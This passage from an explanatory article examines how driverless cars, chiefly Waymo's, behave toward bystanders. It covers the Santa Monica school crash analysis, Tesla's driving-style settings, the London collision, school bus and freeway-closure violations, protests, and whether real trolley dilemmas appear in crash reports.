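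The comparison covers only what happened once the girl appeared. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), which uses the same model, distinguishes avoiding a dangerous situation from responding to one, and tests only the response. Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful and competent driver would have reacted to the risk of the setting itself. Such a driver could have seen the children, double-parked vehicles and crossing guard nearby before the girl ran out.

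By a rough calculation, a car travelling at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had braked as hard as the Waymo from the same point. When a car brakes steadily, the square of its speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its starting speed. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to under 6, reducing the square of its speed by at least 17² − 6², or 253. For a car at 15 mph, the square of the speed is only 225. This is not a finding by the investigators, and a slower car would have arrived at a different moment, when the girl might have been somewhere else.

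The speed limit rose from 15 to 25 mph about 40 feet before the place where the car hit her. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* suggests that the car was probably speeding in the 15 mph zone moments earlier. This is plausible, because a car going 17 mph covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds, but the preliminary account does not give the car's speed in that zone. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) states that the investigation will examine the car's speed and whether it "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school.

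A federal regulator is therefore considering Himmelreich's question about how fast a car should approach a crossing it cannot see clearly. Waymo disclosed that it had judged its car's reaction against a modelled driver, and anyone could look up how that driver was defined. In its statement, the company did not explain how the car chooses its speed near a school or who decided that 17 mph was acceptable.

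Some residents called for Waymo to suspend its service, while some local advocates defended it, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*. Passengers do not seem to have left in large numbers. Waymo's weekly rides in California reached a new high in April, three months after the Santa Monica crash, though they might have grown faster without it.

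### Choosing how assertively a car drives

Tesla lets drivers make some of these choices themselves by selecting a driving style for its Full Self-Driving software, which changes how the car behaves around other road users. The software requires a person to supervise it and remain responsible, so a privately owned Tesla using it is not a driverless car in the sense used here. In October 2025, Tesla brought back a style called "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the next most aggressive style. NHTSA said it had contacted the company for more information.

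In an earlier case, Tesla's "Assertive" driving style could let the car roll through a junction where every driver has to stop. According to Tesla's recall filing of early 2022, the conditions included a speed below 5.6 mph and no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. Many human drivers also roll through these junctions, although it is illegal. Tesla disabled the function in almost 54,000 vehicles after meetings with NHTSA.

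Tesla wrote the rule's conditions, the driver selected the driving style, and the regulator decided that neither was entitled to make this choice. A pedestrian at the junction had no say and could not tell which style an approaching car was using. The choice of style is a small, real version of the ethical knob, though Tesla presents it as a matter of comfort and speed, not of how much risk to impose on others.

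Waymo decides for its passengers how assertively its cars drive. In late 2025, a manager told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company had been making its cars more assertive because very passive ones struggled in busy traffic. A car that always waits for a large gap may never merge and delays the people behind it, while one that takes smaller gaps makes other drivers brake. Other road users could notice the new behaviour, but they had no say in it, and a newspaper interview is an unreliable way for them to learn why it had changed.

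### A photograph from London

On 27 June 2026, a Waymo turning right out of a queue on the Old Kent Road in London collided with a motorcycle coming the other way. A passer-by posted a photograph on the social network Bluesky. O'Malley (2026) writes in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into...* that many people took it as conclusive proof that autonomous vehicles were dangerous and did not belong on British streets.

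Waymo told O'Malley that an employee had been driving manually. According to O'Malley, the car had been driving itself until it stopped in traffic, and the employee then took control and pulled out. The motorcyclist was able to walk and declined an ambulance. This account depends on what the company told one journalist, and some people on Bluesky remained sceptical. Waymo said it was cooperating with the local authorities.

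People in this case judged the software without knowing its rules or even whether it was driving. A visible signal that the car was driving itself, like the one in the American survey of Democrats and Republicans, might have corrected them or at least given them a reason to wait before judging. Publishing the rule for right turns would not have corrected them.

Enthusiasts can also overstate the safety of driverless cars. O'Malley writes of American and Chinese robotaxis that "nobody is dying or getting hurt", but Teoh and colleagues had counted 14 driverless Waymo crashes with known injuries by the end of 2024, though the cars probably caused few of them.

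### School buses, roadworks and emergency scenes

Many conflicts with bystanders involve no collision, so they do not appear in the crash comparisons. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, but Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past such buses. The company recalled its software in December 2025 and said the fix had been in place since 17 November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA has now opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the fix, and that Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

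Parents object because the cars broke this rule. They do not need to be told where it came from. State legislatures wrote it, and drivers learn it before they get a licence.

Construction workers have a similar complaint. On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into a closed section of a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions at the closure. Its cars had also entered freeway construction zones in May, after which the company stopped freeway rides for more than two months and recalled 3,871 vehicles.

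On 11 November, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its other cities. The ban became public only on 17 November, when a local newspaper reported it. The order was already in effect during those six days, but passengers and road workers could have known less about the danger than the regulator did.

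San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of incidents in 2023 in which driverless cars got in firefighters' way, for instance by stopping near a fire or blocking an engine. Human drivers at such a scene understand a wave or a shout. A driverless car that stops whenever it is unsure may be following a cautious rule, but if it stops in front of a fire engine, it can endanger someone its sensors will never detect.

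### Protests and vandalism

In July 2023, activists in San Francisco discovered that they could disable a driverless car by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet, and encouraged others to do the same. They objected to the cars' safety record and their effects on public space and public transport. State regulators nevertheless allowed Waymo and Cruise to expand their paid services the following month.

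A crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown destroyed a Waymo with a firework in February 2024. In June 2025, people set several Waymos on fire in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. The protests were mainly about federal immigration policy, so the Los Angeles fires are poor evidence of what anyone thought about the software. Hubbard reports that the protests reduced Waymo's ridership until September.

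Uber and Lyft drivers have an economic reason to object. In Los Angeles, they have been working and earning less overall since Waymo arrived, according to an analysis described in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). Other changes in the market could have contributed.

### The search for a real trolley case

None of the crashes examined here resembled a trolley dilemma. In several of the worst, someone else's mistake sent a person or vehicle into the driverless car. In Dallas in August 2026, a driver hit a man, knocking him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

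Federal reports describe similar events. In Miami Beach in July, a car making a U-turn knocked down a cyclist and pushed the bicycle into a stationary Waymo (The Machine Record, *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*). In Los Angeles in September, an SUV crossed three lanes the wrong way and hit a Waymo that was slowing to yield, according to another report in The Machine Record. Both Waymos were braking or had already stopped, which fits Davnall's argument that an emergency stop is the best response.

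The companies write these reports themselves, so the reports are weak evidence that dilemmas never happen. An account of a crash need not mention a manoeuvre that the software evaluated but did not carry out. Jang also found that, of 112 crashes in which an airbag went off, at least 20 had descriptions that left this out, even though the company had recorded it elsewhere in the same report.

The wording of the companies' crash descriptions can also affect who appears responsible. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from these descriptions and told it to consider only where the vehicles touched. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other party, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Neither Jang nor Teoh and colleagues looked for dilemmas. To find one, an investigator would probably need records from the car's planning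 software showing the paths it evaluated and the risk it assigned to each.
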